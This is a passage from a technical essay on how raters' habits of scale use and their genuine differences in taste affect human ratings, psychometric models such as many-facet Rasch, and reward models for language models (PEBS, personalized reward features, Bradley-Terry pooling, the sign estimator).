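Short interviews would be most useful for the raters in the second row, because their scores have several explanations. The interviewer could show Ben three summaries that he scored 40 and ask what was wrong with them, what would have made them a 60, and whether he would have published them. If he says that 40 is a decent mark and he would publish all three, the developer has a reason to attribute his low scores to how he uses the scale. If he says that they all bury the main fact, and can point to where, his scores reflect an opinion. The developer should also interview some raters with unremarkable scores, since a rater who marks harshly but likes the summaries can end up with ordinary scores. People may invent reasons for a mark they gave without thinking, so the interviewer should ask about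 specific summaries and check whether the reasons fit the rater's other scores.

The developer could add willingness to pay and a measure of values for the items where strength of preference or harm matters most. Even with all this, the developer would know only how to translate each rater's numbers into a shared scale. Benjamin and colleagues say that a shared scale is necessary but not sufficient for comparing groups' well-being. Researchers must also assume that people understood the question as intended, that a point means the same gain everywhere on the scale, and that adding up people's well-being is the right way to judge a group. Similarly, if Ana's and Ben's ratings of a summary both translate to 70 on the shared scale, the developer still has to decide whether that means they care about it equally.

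### When the anchor is contested

The choice of anchors can bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. Suppose Ben evaluates every text anchor e_j points higher or lower than other people do. His scores for the anchors are then

z_kj = a_j + b_j·(w_k + e_j)

A developer who assumes that everyone evaluates the anchors alike takes e_j to be zero, so their estimate of Ben's offset, a_j, is actually a_j + b_j·e_j. With circles, e_j should be close to zero and the estimate is about right. But if the anchors are news summaries that Ben dislikes as much as the others, e_j equals his general liking, d_j, and the correction removes a_j + b_j·d_j. Mean-centring removes the same mixture of habit and opinion, but here the developer believes they have evidence that it is all habit.

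This mistake can have serious consequences when raters are judging harm. In the earlier two-group example, the developer blocked the second item because group G rated it 3, although group H rated it only 2. Suppose the developer now chooses a mild ethnic joke about group G as an anchor, assuming it harms everyone equally. Group H rates it 1 and group G rates it 2. The developer concludes that G's ratings are one point too high and subtracts a point from each. The second item falls from 3 to 2, and the developer unblocks it. If the joke really does hurt members of G more, their higher rating of it was no reason to lower their other ratings.

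If the developer uses circles instead and both groups score them alike, the ratings don't change and the second item stays blocked. This doesn't prove that members of G find the item more harmful, because much of scale use is specific to a topic and they might use higher numbers for harm in particular. Circles can therefore leave too much scale use in the ratings. Contested jokes have the opposite problem, because adjusting with them can remove too much opinion.

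Repeating the analysis with different anchors is one way to find out how much this matters. In slides for a workshop, Kaiser (2026) proposes doing this with Benjamin and colleagues' calibration questions, because stable results would suggest that people see the questions in roughly the same way. For the developer, a stable result would mean that the decision to block the second item doesn't depend on the joke. But stability is weaker evidence if all the anchors share a fault. Ten jokes about the same group would give much the same answer as one, even if that answer was wrong.

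If the decision changes with the anchors, more ratings of the same kind won't settle it. The developer could ask experts or a larger crowd how harmful the joke "truly" is, but that means choosing whose evaluation counts. Someone has to give reasons, independent of the scores, for thinking the joke is or isn't equally harmful to both groups.

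## Statistical models of severity and taste

A developer who has no anchors can still estimate how severe each rater is, as long as different raters score some of the same responses. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It assumes that every response has a single quality that all raters see, so it can't distinguish a rater who dislikes the responses from one who habitually scores low. Several newer models relax this assumption and recover some of the differences of opinion that the basic model treats as severity or noise.

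### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one score over the score just below it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for ratings of summaries:

log [P(k + 1) / P(k)] = θ_i − δ_c − ρ_j − τ_k

Here P(k) is the probability that rater j gives response i a score of k on criterion c, such as coherence. The right-hand side has four terms:

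- θ_i is the quality of response i. A better response makes the higher score more likely.
- δ_c is the difficulty of criterion c. If even good summaries rarely get high marks for coverage, then coverage is a difficult criterion.
- ρ_j is the severity of rater j.
- τ_k is the threshold between a score of k and a score of k + 1. It is high if raters are reluctant to take that step, for example from a 6 to a perfect 7.

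Suppose a summary has a quality of 2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 1. If Ana's severity is 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, and she is about 1.6 times as likely to give a 6 as a 5. If Ben's severity is 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, and he is about 0.6 times as likely to give a 6 as a 5.

The offset in the straight-line model lowers every score by the same number of points. In the Rasch model, severity changes the odds of a higher score, so it lowers a middling summary's score more than that of a superb one, which may get a 7 from both raters.

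Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let the thresholds differ between raters, to detect those who avoid the ends of the scale. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives a middle score to summaries of very different quality. But widely spaced thresholds, like a narrow spread of scores, may reflect either caution or mild opinions.

Thresholds can also show whether a scale's steps work as intended, since each threshold should be higher than the last. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer questions about hateful comments, most of them on five-point scales. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order. Yet the models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so raters can agree even when the steps of their scale don't work as intended.

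### Why a general dislike counts as severity

The Rasch model can't separate habit from dislike any better than the straight-line model can. Suppose Ben's scores depend on the shared quality θ_i, his general liking d_j, his taste pattern g_ij and a habit of scoring low, h_j. Then

log [P(k + 1) / P(k)] = θ_i + d_j + g_ij − h_j − δ_c − τ_k

Neither d_j nor h_j changes from one summary to the next, so the model reports only the difference between them:

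ρ_j = h_j − d_j

The model attributes all of this difference to severity because it uses one quality value per response for all raters. That is reasonable when raters judge whether a summary misquotes a figure, but much less so when they judge how good the summary is overall.

The model has no term for the taste pattern, so it treats g_ij as noise. Rasch analysts test how well each rater's scores fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that these analysts treat a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, not as a reason to adjust the model. Dana, who strongly prefers P when everyone else prefers Q, would fit poorly. But Ben would fit well simply because his scores rise and fall with everyone else's, so a good fit doesn't show that a rater's severity is just a habit.

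### A new ranking for OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the Rasch model to reanalyze OpenAI's ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 "policies", OpenAI's term for any method of producing them. Most policies were language models, but one was human writing and another copied the article's first three sentences.

After adjustment for severity and rater-specific thresholds, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both the human-written summaries and T5, the language model with the best raw average. The larger of the two had ranked third among the language models on raw averages, behind T5 and a model trained on summaries from the same news sites. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that rankings by raw score misrepresent how the models compare.

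The change in ranking is not good evidence for that conclusion. Part of the change had nothing to do with severity, because the larger feedback model had already risen to second place in a simpler analysis with no rater terms. The design should also have limited the effect of severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, a harsh rater lowered every policy's average by a similar amount. The coverage must have had gaps, because 6,312 ratings is only about ten per article, but it isn't clear that they were large enough to reorder the top of the ranking.

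A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model for each policy, after finding that they couldn't estimate one with a term for policy. Each rater has a different severity for each policy they scored, and these severities often varied considerably. Differences of opinion about the policies could produce this variation, as could noise, since some of the samples were small, but a fixed habit of scoring low would not. If a rater dislikes one policy's style more than other raters do, the analysis gives that rater a high severity for that policy and then corrects for it. The correction can therefore remove the opinions that a comparison of policies is supposed to collect.

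This may have happened with the larger feedback model. One of its raters, Rater 10, was severe and kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat this as a reason the model's raw average was too low. But Rater 10's scores would look the same if the rater thought the summaries were mediocre.

Separate analyses are also hard to compare because each has its own zero point. Adding 1 to every quality and severity estimate in one policy's analysis leaves the predicted scores unchanged but moves that policy up the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't describe how they aligned the 19 zero points.

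A better test would be to have a new panel of raters score every policy's summaries of the same articles. If the adjusted ranking predicted the new panel's ranking better than the raw averages did, developers would have a reason to trust it. This is hard to check with the existing data, since only 371 summaries had ratings from at least two people.

### Severity that depends on the criterion

One way to relax the basic model is to give each rater a separate severity for each criterion. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show why this can matter with a study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on nine criteria, and two of them, A and B, did nearly all the scoring.

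On an index combining the nine criteria, reviewer B scored recordings 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did in the same batches. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for latency (delays in the agent's replies) but only 0.13 for conversation structure. The reviewers agreed on whether the video froze and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. Zhang and Esposito conclude that severity is large for judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and close to zero for recorded events, such as a freeze.

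The explanation is plausible but rests mainly on two people. It also doesn't fit every criterion neatly, because A and B agreed about how well the agent handled interruptions, even though that seems to involve judgments of degree too. Most criteria got full marks in more than 90% of recordings, which left the reviewers little room to differ.

A reviewer who generally gives low marks would probably give them on most criteria. In the same batches, however, reviewer B flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than reviewer A and gave overall impressions that were about the same or slightly higher. So B probably didn't dislike the agent in general. B may have had a stricter standard for pauses or found them more annoying, and Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't tell which reviewer is right.

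They didn't need to know whether B was fussy or had a good point about pauses, because they were asking whether the agent had improved, and B's arrival didn't change the agent. B joined partway through the study and pulled the average down just as the agent seems to have been getting better. The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewers and 0.124 in A's scores alone. Correcting for severity is easy to justify when the question is about change over time and the raters change too.

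To estimate each rater's severity on each criterion, a developer needs different raters to score the same batches on every criterion. Which rater scores a recording must not depend on its difficulty, and each rater's severity should stay fairly steady. In this study, severity was only roughly steady, since the gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also includes a term for a rater being unusually harsh or generous towards a particular response. This term is close to the taste pattern with the sign reversed. The model centres it on zero for each rater, so a rater's dislike of all the responses still counts as severity.

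If raters score several criteria, the model can separate this term from noise, because the term applies to all of a rater's scores for a response. If Dana gives P unusually high marks for accuracy, clarity and usefulness, she probably favours it. But she may have been in a good mood when she read it, and only a second rating on another day could rule that out. Mignemi and colleagues describe raters as more consistent when this term varies little, so by their definition a rater with strong and stable personal tastes is inconsistent.

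### Severity that depends on whom a comment targets

In hate-speech data, a rater's severity may depend on which group a comment attacks. According to *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that ratings differed systematically depending on whether a comment targeted the rater's own identity group.

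A Rasch model can represent this by adding a term for each combination of rater and target group:

log [P(k + 1) / P(k)] = θ_i − δ_c − ρ_j − κ_jt − τ_k

The new term, κ_jt, measures how much more severe rater j is towards comments about group t than towards comments in general. If each rater's terms average zero across target groups, researchers can use the model to identify raters who are unusually sensitive to comments about one group, but not to distinguish raters who find all the comments more hateful from those who just give higher ratings.

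To estimate this term, researchers need each rater, or each group of similar raters, to score comments about several targets, and other people to score the same comments. They also need to know whom each comment is about. Sachdeva and Boudol tested language models for this kind of sensitivity using 5,990 comments. At least four people had rated each comment, and at least 75% of them agreed on a single target.

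Such differences may reflect real harm, although the psychometric term for them, "differential rater functioning", suggests a fault. Members of a group may recognize a coded insult that others miss, or be hurt more by it, and subtracting κ_jt would then make the rating a less accurate measure of harm. The subtraction would improve accuracy if the raters were just quicker to defend their own group against harmless remarks.

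### Groups of raters with their own scales

Some differences between raters don't follow a criterion or target that researchers can name in advance. To find such differences, Cucco and colleagues used a model to sort raters into groups. They had ten people read 3,000 social media comments about immigration and mark each one as racist or not. All ten agreed that 5.2% of the comments were racist and that 23.8% were not, but they disagreed about the other 71%. The number of comments each rater marked as racist ranged from 379 to 1,575.

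In the model, each group of raters has its own scale of how racist the comments are:

P(rater j marks comment i as racist) = Φ(λ_j·θ_ig − γ_j)

Here θ_ig is how racist comment i is on the scale of rater j's group, g. The number λ_j measures how closely j's answers follow that scale, and γ_j is j's threshold, which is high for raters who need more convincing that a comment is racist. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The model estimates the number of groups from the data and places each rater in exactly one.

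It found two groups, of six and four raters. The two groups' scales had a correlation of 0.60, so they agreed about most comments. They disagreed mainly about opinionated comments on political subjects, where people dispute what separates an opinion from a racist remark. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, because the larger group would win six to four whenever each group voted as a block.

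The two groups differed in which comments they found racist, but had similar thresholds for calling a comment racist. Raters' thresholds averaged about 0.8 in each group and ranged from about zero to well above 1.5 in both. A basic Rasch model would have estimated a severity for each rater and treated the remaining disagreement as noise.

Even this model can't show whether one group thinks the comments are more racist in general, because it fixes the average of each group's scale at zero. If one group found every comment more racist than the other group did, the model would give that group lower thresholds, just as it would if its members were quicker to use the word "racist".

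The method needs many answers from each rater and a lot of overlap in the items they judge. Here all ten raters judged every comment, with little training and no attempt to resolve their disagreements. They didn't need to judge the comments twice, because a pattern that several people share is unlikely to be noise. But when only one rater holds an opinion, no other rater's answers support it, and the model treats it as error. The ten raters also had similar social backgrounds, so a more varied panel might have divided differently.

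### How much taste is personal

Measuring one person's taste takes repeated ratings. Psychologists have studied this problem using ratings of facial attractiveness. Many had claimed that people largely agree on which faces are attractive, but Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that they had misread their evidence.

Researchers usually reported a high Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable an average rating is. But the average of enough raters' scores is reliable even if the raters barely agree with one another. With 80 raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10, alpha is about 0.90.

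A low correlation between raters doesn't prove that their tastes differ, because people are also inconsistent when they rate the same things twice. Hönekopp gives the example of raters whose scores correlate at 0.40 both with other people's scores and with their own earlier ones. They agree with others as much as with themselves, so all the stable variation in their ratings comes from shared taste. If the correlation with their own earlier scores were 0.80 and the correlation with other people's were still 0.40, about half of the stable variation would be personal.

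Hönekopp's method is to have every rater score every face at least twice and divide the stable variation into three parts. V_shared is how much the faces differ in their average rating, V_pattern is how much raters differ in which faces they favour, and V_level is how much raters differ in their average score. V_shared clearly reflects shared taste and V_pattern clearly reflects private taste, but V_level is ambiguous.

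To show why, Hönekopp imagines three people, Peter, Paul and Mary, whose faces get average ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Jessica repeatedly rates them 1, 2 and 3. Like Ben, she may just use lower numbers, or she may like the faces less. She ranks them in the usual order either way, but liking them less could still affect what she does. Another rater, Anne, might go on a date with Paul, while Jessica might prefer to stay at home with a book.

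Psychologists have argued for both readings, and Hönekopp thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. He therefore calculates the share of private taste in two ways. If a rater's average is only scale use, the share is

V_pattern / (V_pattern + V_shared)

If it is part of the rater's taste, the share is

(V_pattern + V_level) / (V_pattern + V_level + V_shared)

The second figure is higher unless all raters have the same average. If V_pattern and V_shared are equal, the first formula gives 50%. The second gives 60% if V_level is half as large as either of them, and 67% if all three are equal. In each case, the two figures come from the same ratings and differ only in what we assume a low average means.

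Hönekopp concluded from three experiments that private taste is about as powerful as shared taste. Later researchers have found something similar for other judgments. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) had ten students for each of six traits rate 200 faces twice. Private and shared taste explained similar amounts of the variation in ratings of attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance.

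The share of private taste also depends on what people are rating. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that Hönekopp's results differed considerably depending on how varied the faces were. A developer could produce the same effect by adding garbled answers to a batch, because everyone would score them low and V_shared would increase. If V_shared tripled while V_pattern stayed the same, the first formula's 50% would fall to 25%, even though nobody's opinion of the other answers had changed.

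A developer who wants to know how much raters' tastes differ should therefore have them score a typical sample of responses twice and report both figures. The interpretation of the raters' averages makes little difference if the figures are close, but if they are far apart, the developer would need anchors or interviews to narrow the range.

### When more than one score seems right

The models so far assume that a rater has one evaluation of a response and reports it with some noise and a habitual way of using the scale. But a rater may find several answers reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. Raters may interpret the question differently, make mistakes, or find more than one answer acceptable and choose differently among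 them.

Their model begins with the set of answers each rater would accept after careful thought. For a yes-or-no question, a rater may accept only yes, only no, or both. If θ* lists the share of raters with each set, and O lists the share who end up giving each answer, then

O = F(E·θ*)

The matrix E describes how often a careless rater mistakenly reports a different set from the one they would accept on reflection. The matrix F describes how often someone who accepts both answers picks yes when forced to choose one.

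Different opinions can produce the same answers. Suppose two panels of 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic, and people who would accept either answer choose "toxic" a quarter of the time.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Answer "toxic" | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Second panel | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

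Both panels answer "toxic" 40 times. But if the developer removes any comment that at least half the raters could reasonably call toxic, the comment comes down with the second panel but not with the first.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, their responses show which answers they would accept only if the form has an option for every possible set of acceptable answers. The developer could add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable, or ask them to tick every answer they would accept. In simulations that used human ratings to choose between automated judges, one rating per item on a form with all the options worked as well as three ratings per item on a form without them.

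Guerdan and colleagues also used an existing dataset of toxicity ratings to compare five language models as judges. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the ratings can't show what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human raters' decisions most often if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30% or more.

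This model assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve ties in the same way, so it omits the kind of difference the Rasch model was built to measure. Asking people for every score they would accept doesn't depend on that assumption. If Ana and Ben would both accept anything from 4 to 6 for a summary, but she writes 6 and he writes 4, the two-point gap comes from how they choose between acceptable scores. If she would accept only a 6 and he only a 4, the gap remains and could reflect either habit or opinion.

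## Training reward models on people who use the scale differently

How a developer should handle differences in raters' levels and spreads depends on the reward model's purpose. The developer may want one reward for everyone, a separate reward for each person, or a reward model that preserves the distribution of people's views. The last two are goals of pluralistic reward learning, which represents differences between people instead of fitting one average person.

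*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system with one reward for everyone can either always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or pick answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. If it has a reward for each person, it can give everyone the answer they prefer.

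If a single reward is used only to choose between responses to the same prompt, the developer can remove differences in how high or low raters tend to score, preferably by estimating each rater's severity from responses that several raters scored. If the reward is also used to decide whether a response is safe enough to show anyone, the developer should keep the differences that are genuine. How widely each rater's scores are spread matters even for simple choices between responses. Without outside evidence, the developer has to choose a convention for how much each rater counts, whether they keep differences in spread or remove them.

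If each person has a separate reward function, the order in which Ben ranks responses is enough to pick the best one for him, so removing the level and spread of his scores doesn't harm that choice. When the developer's data are scores, modeling his level and spread is often better than removing them, because a reward model that accounts for his low scoring can learn more from his 4s. His level does matter if the system has to decide whether any of its answers is good enough for him or whether to try again.

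Normalization does the most damage when the aim is to preserve the distribution of views. Suppose 30% of people think that every answer to some question is harmful. Subtracting each rater's average would make these people look like everyone else. But a model that reproduced everyone's raw scores perfectly would preserve their habits in using the scale along with their views. The developer therefore has to remove the differences that come from scale use while keeping genuine differences in level and spread, which requires anchors or other outside evidence.

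### Fitting each rater's offset and slope

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models differences between raters without changing the reward model. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trains one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fits an offset and a slope for each rater:

y_ij = a_j + b_j·r_i + noise

This is the straight-line model of scale use, except that the shared reward r_i for response i replaces rater j's own evaluation of it. Raj centres the rewards separately for each rater, so the fitted offset is the average of that rater's scores.

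An average of six scores is a shaky guide to how someone will score in future. PEBS therefore moves each rater's estimate toward the population's, and moves it further when the rater has given fewer scores:

shrunk a_j = ω_j·â_j + (1 − ω_j)·a_pop

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here â_j is the offset estimated from the rater's own scores, and a_pop is the population's offset. The variance τ² measures how much raters' true offsets differ, and V_j measures the sampling error in â_j. If raters' offsets differ a lot and the rater has given many scores, ω_j is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to â_j. Slopes are adjusted the same way, with their own variances.

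Raj's main test used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the responses from 0 to 100. The variance of the offsets was about 116. A typical score fell 23.5 points from the fitted line, so the sampling variance V_j of an average of n scores is roughly 23.5²/n. Suppose the population's offset is 60 and Ben's six scores average 40. Then V_j is 92, ω_j is 116/(116 + 92) = 0.56, and Ben's shrunk offset is about 49. If he had given 60 scores with the same average, V_j would be 9.2, ω_j would be 0.93, and his shrunk offset would be about 41.

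Raj fitted offsets and slopes to some of the scores from 1,394 PRISM raters, each of whom had given at least six, and predicted the rest. With one line for all raters, the root mean squared error was 25.52 points. PEBS, which fits each rater's line with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.58%, to 23.33. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the improvement came from fitting each rater separately.

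PEBS improves predictions on PRISM mainly because it learns each person's offset, or how high they tend to score. Personal offsets with a common slope reduced the error by 7.46%, while personal slopes with a common offset reduced it by only 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses.

The reduction was smaller in harder tests, at 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later scores from their earlier ones and 5.88% when he left out a whole conversation at a time. PEBS also needs at least five scores per person. With three, it predicted scores less accurately than the global line.

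PEBS brought a similar improvement on PluriHarms, a dataset of 15,000 ratings in which 100 people judged the harm in 150 prompts on a 0–100 scale, reducing the error by 9.66%. But using either personal offsets or personal slopes alone made the predictions worse than the global line, and only using both helped. Raj doesn't explain why harm ratings should differ from PRISM's scores in this way.

PEBS failed badly on two base models (the language models from which Raj built the reward models). Raj ran these tests on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so he treated each of its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as a rater. When the reward models were trained on coherence scores alone, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but nearly tripled it with Llama-3-8B and more than doubled it with Yi-1.5-34B. PEBS didn't fail this way on coherence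 when the reward models were built from the same two base models but trained on verbosity. The two reward models on which PEBS failed had given very similar predictions for different responses, which may have left too little variation to fit a slope, though Raj doesn't claim to have found the cause.

These failures are weak evidence about how PEBS treats human raters, because they involved five attributes of a response rather than five people. They do suggest that an offset and slope can't fix a reward model that hardly distinguishes between responses. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three base models that Raj tried.

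The reward model picked the response that a rater preferred in 68.34% of pairs, both before and after the PEBS correction. The correction keeps two responses in the same order whenever the rater's slope is positive. If response X has a higher reward than response Y, then a_j + b_j·r_X is also higher than a_j + b_j·r_Y, whatever the offset. One rater's slope was slightly negative, but this didn't change the figure. PEBS can make the size of a predicted score more accurate, which matters when there is a threshold, but it can't help find a response that Ben likes better.

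### What the fitted offset means

The accuracy of PEBS isn't evidence of whether an offset is bias or opinion, because the fitted offset is the same mixture of habit and general liking that mean-centring removes. The error would fall by the same 8.58% whether every offset in PRISM were a habit or an opinion.

Raj argues that "between-rater value differences" account for most of the variation in slopes on PRISM, because rating noise is far too small to produce it. That is good evidence that the differences are stable, but they could still come from stable habits in using the scale. Elsewhere Raj more cautiously calls cultural differences in values one plausible source. He also checked whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, predicted raters' offsets. Only gender did, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This doesn't settle whether the differences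 come from habits or values, because two people of the same age and politics can differ in both.

When a rater orders responses differently from the shared reward, PEBS treats her disagreement mostly as noise. Suppose the shared rewards for four responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and she scores them 60, 20, 20 and 60. The best straight line through her scores is flat at 40, so her clear preferences, 20 points above or below the line, count as errors. Shrinkage then tilts the line upward, toward the population's slope. PEBS would therefore predict that she prefers the third response to the first, even though she scored the first 40 points higher. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because PEBS has no term for her pattern of tastes.

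Shrinkage also makes raters look more alike than they are, which is a problem for a developer who wants to preserve the distribution of views. If every rater gave six scores, the shrunk offsets would have a variance of about 0.56 × 116 = 65, compared with 116 for the true offsets, even though predictions for individual raters would improve on average. The developer can avoid this by simulating raters from the estimated variance of 116 instead of counting up the shrunk offsets. Shrinkage most affects raters with few scores and unusual offsets. Raj reports that it helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%, and recommends a separate check on minority raters, since people from underrepresented groups may be the ones who gave few scores.

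### Learning separate tastes

To choose a better response for someone with unusual tastes, a reward model has to learn which responses that person favours. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt. One part of the system summarizes a few of a user's comparisons as a hidden variable, z, and needs no other information about the user. The reward model takes both the response and z as input, so it can give the same long answer a high reward for a user who has chosen detailed answers before and a low one for a user who has chosen brief ones. The paper reports improvements of 10–25% over existing methods on language tasks where users' preferences conflict.

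They also found that rewards could be on very different scales for different users. The comparisons don't force one user's differences in reward onto the same scale as another's. This makes it harder to train a single system on everyone's rewards, since users with large rewards can dominate. Poddar and colleagues responded with a classification scheme based on pairs of responses, which keeps the rewards within bounds. This is a sensible repair for training, but like range scaling, it gives people a common unit by construction and doesn't measure who cares more.

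How much a personalized reward model can help depends on how much its users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets and found that their performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. However, the dataset with the most disagreement used artificial users designed to have opposing preferences. In another dataset, five real people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and each agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, which leaves little room for personalization to improve predictions. How consistently people choose also limits how well any method can predict their choices. Personalization also lowered results on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

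Several newer methods describe responses with a few shared features and give each person their own weights:

r_ij = w_j1·f_i1 + … + w_jK·f_iK

Here f_i1 to f_iK are the features of response i, and w_j1 to w_jK are person j's weights. If the features were brevity and warmth, someone who likes short, businesslike answers would have a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. In practice the reward model learns the features from data, and they may not correspond to qualities we have names for. The model needs only K weights for a new user, and a handful of comparisons might be enough to estimate them. Barreto and colleagues use this design, and so does LoRe, a 2025 method.

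The best test of these weights gives little evidence that they capture real tastes. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero to measure the loss of accuracy. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who typically had 225 comparisons each. The deviations had no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights.

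The method can find personal tastes if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with conflicting tastes, each user's own weights predicted choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. When they planted an artificial preference in PRISM's real responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that real tastes may be weaker than the planted ones or depend on qualities their features don't pick up.

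They also explain why LoRe had seemed to do so much better. Its published code formatted each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, while the chosen response was ordinary text, so a reward model could spot the rejected response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. They say LoRe's creators confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

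This result is odd alongside Raj's. In PRISM, knowing who a rater is helps predict how high they will score, but it didn't help Eldagla and colleagues predict which of two responses the rater would prefer. Perhaps most of the stable differences between raters are in how they use the scale. Perhaps raters differ in how much they like the responses in general but mostly agree about which are better. Or perhaps PRISM has too few comparisons per person to reveal their tastes. Raj's paper gives a hint of this last possibility. It reports that P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, predicted scores better than PEBS did when both were tested on unseen conversations.

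Collecting more comparisons from the same raters only partly solves this. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across all potential users. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each rater makes, because those raters may not resemble the people who will use the system. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But with only one comparison per person, a developer couldn't tell an unusual taste from a careless click. Estimating a person's tastes requires several judgments from that person as well as data from a wide range of people.

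### The hidden unit in comparisons

Comparisons avoid differences in how raters use numbers, but they don't record how good raters think each response is. They also confound how strongly people prefer a response with how consistently they choose it.

Suppose each choice depends on a rater's evaluations of the two responses plus some random error, and let s_j be the typical size of rater j's errors. The Bradley–Terry model for one person is then

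P(j prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−((u_Xj − u_Yj)/s_j))

Adding the same amount to both evaluations still changes nothing, so a rater who finds both responses harmful can produce the same data as one who finds both excellent.

Multiplying the evaluations and s_j by the same number also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose Dana likes X four units more than Y and makes errors of size 2, while Finn likes X two units more and makes errors of size 1. Each will choose X about 88% of the time. Dana's preference is twice as strong as Finn's, but she is half as consistent, perhaps because she reads quickly. Asking them to compare more responses would measure the 88% more precisely, but the data would still identify only the size of the preference divided by the size of the errors, not either one separately.

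Reward models usually set s_j to 1 for everyone, which hides the problem because each person's reward is then measured relative to the size of their errors. Someone with mild preferences who reads every response twice gets the same rewards as someone with strong preferences who skims. Personal weights have the same ambiguity, since doubling all of Dana's weights could mean that she cares more or that she has started reading more carefully.

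Pooling comparisons from different people adds another distortion, even if everyone is equally consistent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two groups. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y by one unit and 30% prefer Y to X by three units. Y has the higher average utility, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. But the first group chooses X 73% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so X wins about 53% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. Making the second group's preference a hundred times stronger would only lower X's share to 51%, because that group already chooses Y nearly every time.

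Aouad and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model with normally distributed data, standard training averages people's utilities, weighting each person by the average variance of their choices. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has a variance of 0.25, while one that goes the same way 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05, so people with strong preferences get less weight. If the typical gap between two responses is one unit for Finn and four units for Eva, Eva has only about 1.8 times his influence. By the formula, a person's influence levels off as their preferences become extremely strong, although Aouad and colleagues write that it falls to zero. Standard training therefore works a little like a limit on each person's influence, although nobody chose it for that reason.

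Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes how training counts mistakes. Standard training tries to match the proportion of people who prefer X to Y. The sign estimator checks only whether the reward model puts the two responses in the same order as the rater did, and every mismatch costs the same. (Since that rule is hard to optimize directly, Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.)

Matching the majority's choice on every pair recovers the order of people's average utilities if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons.

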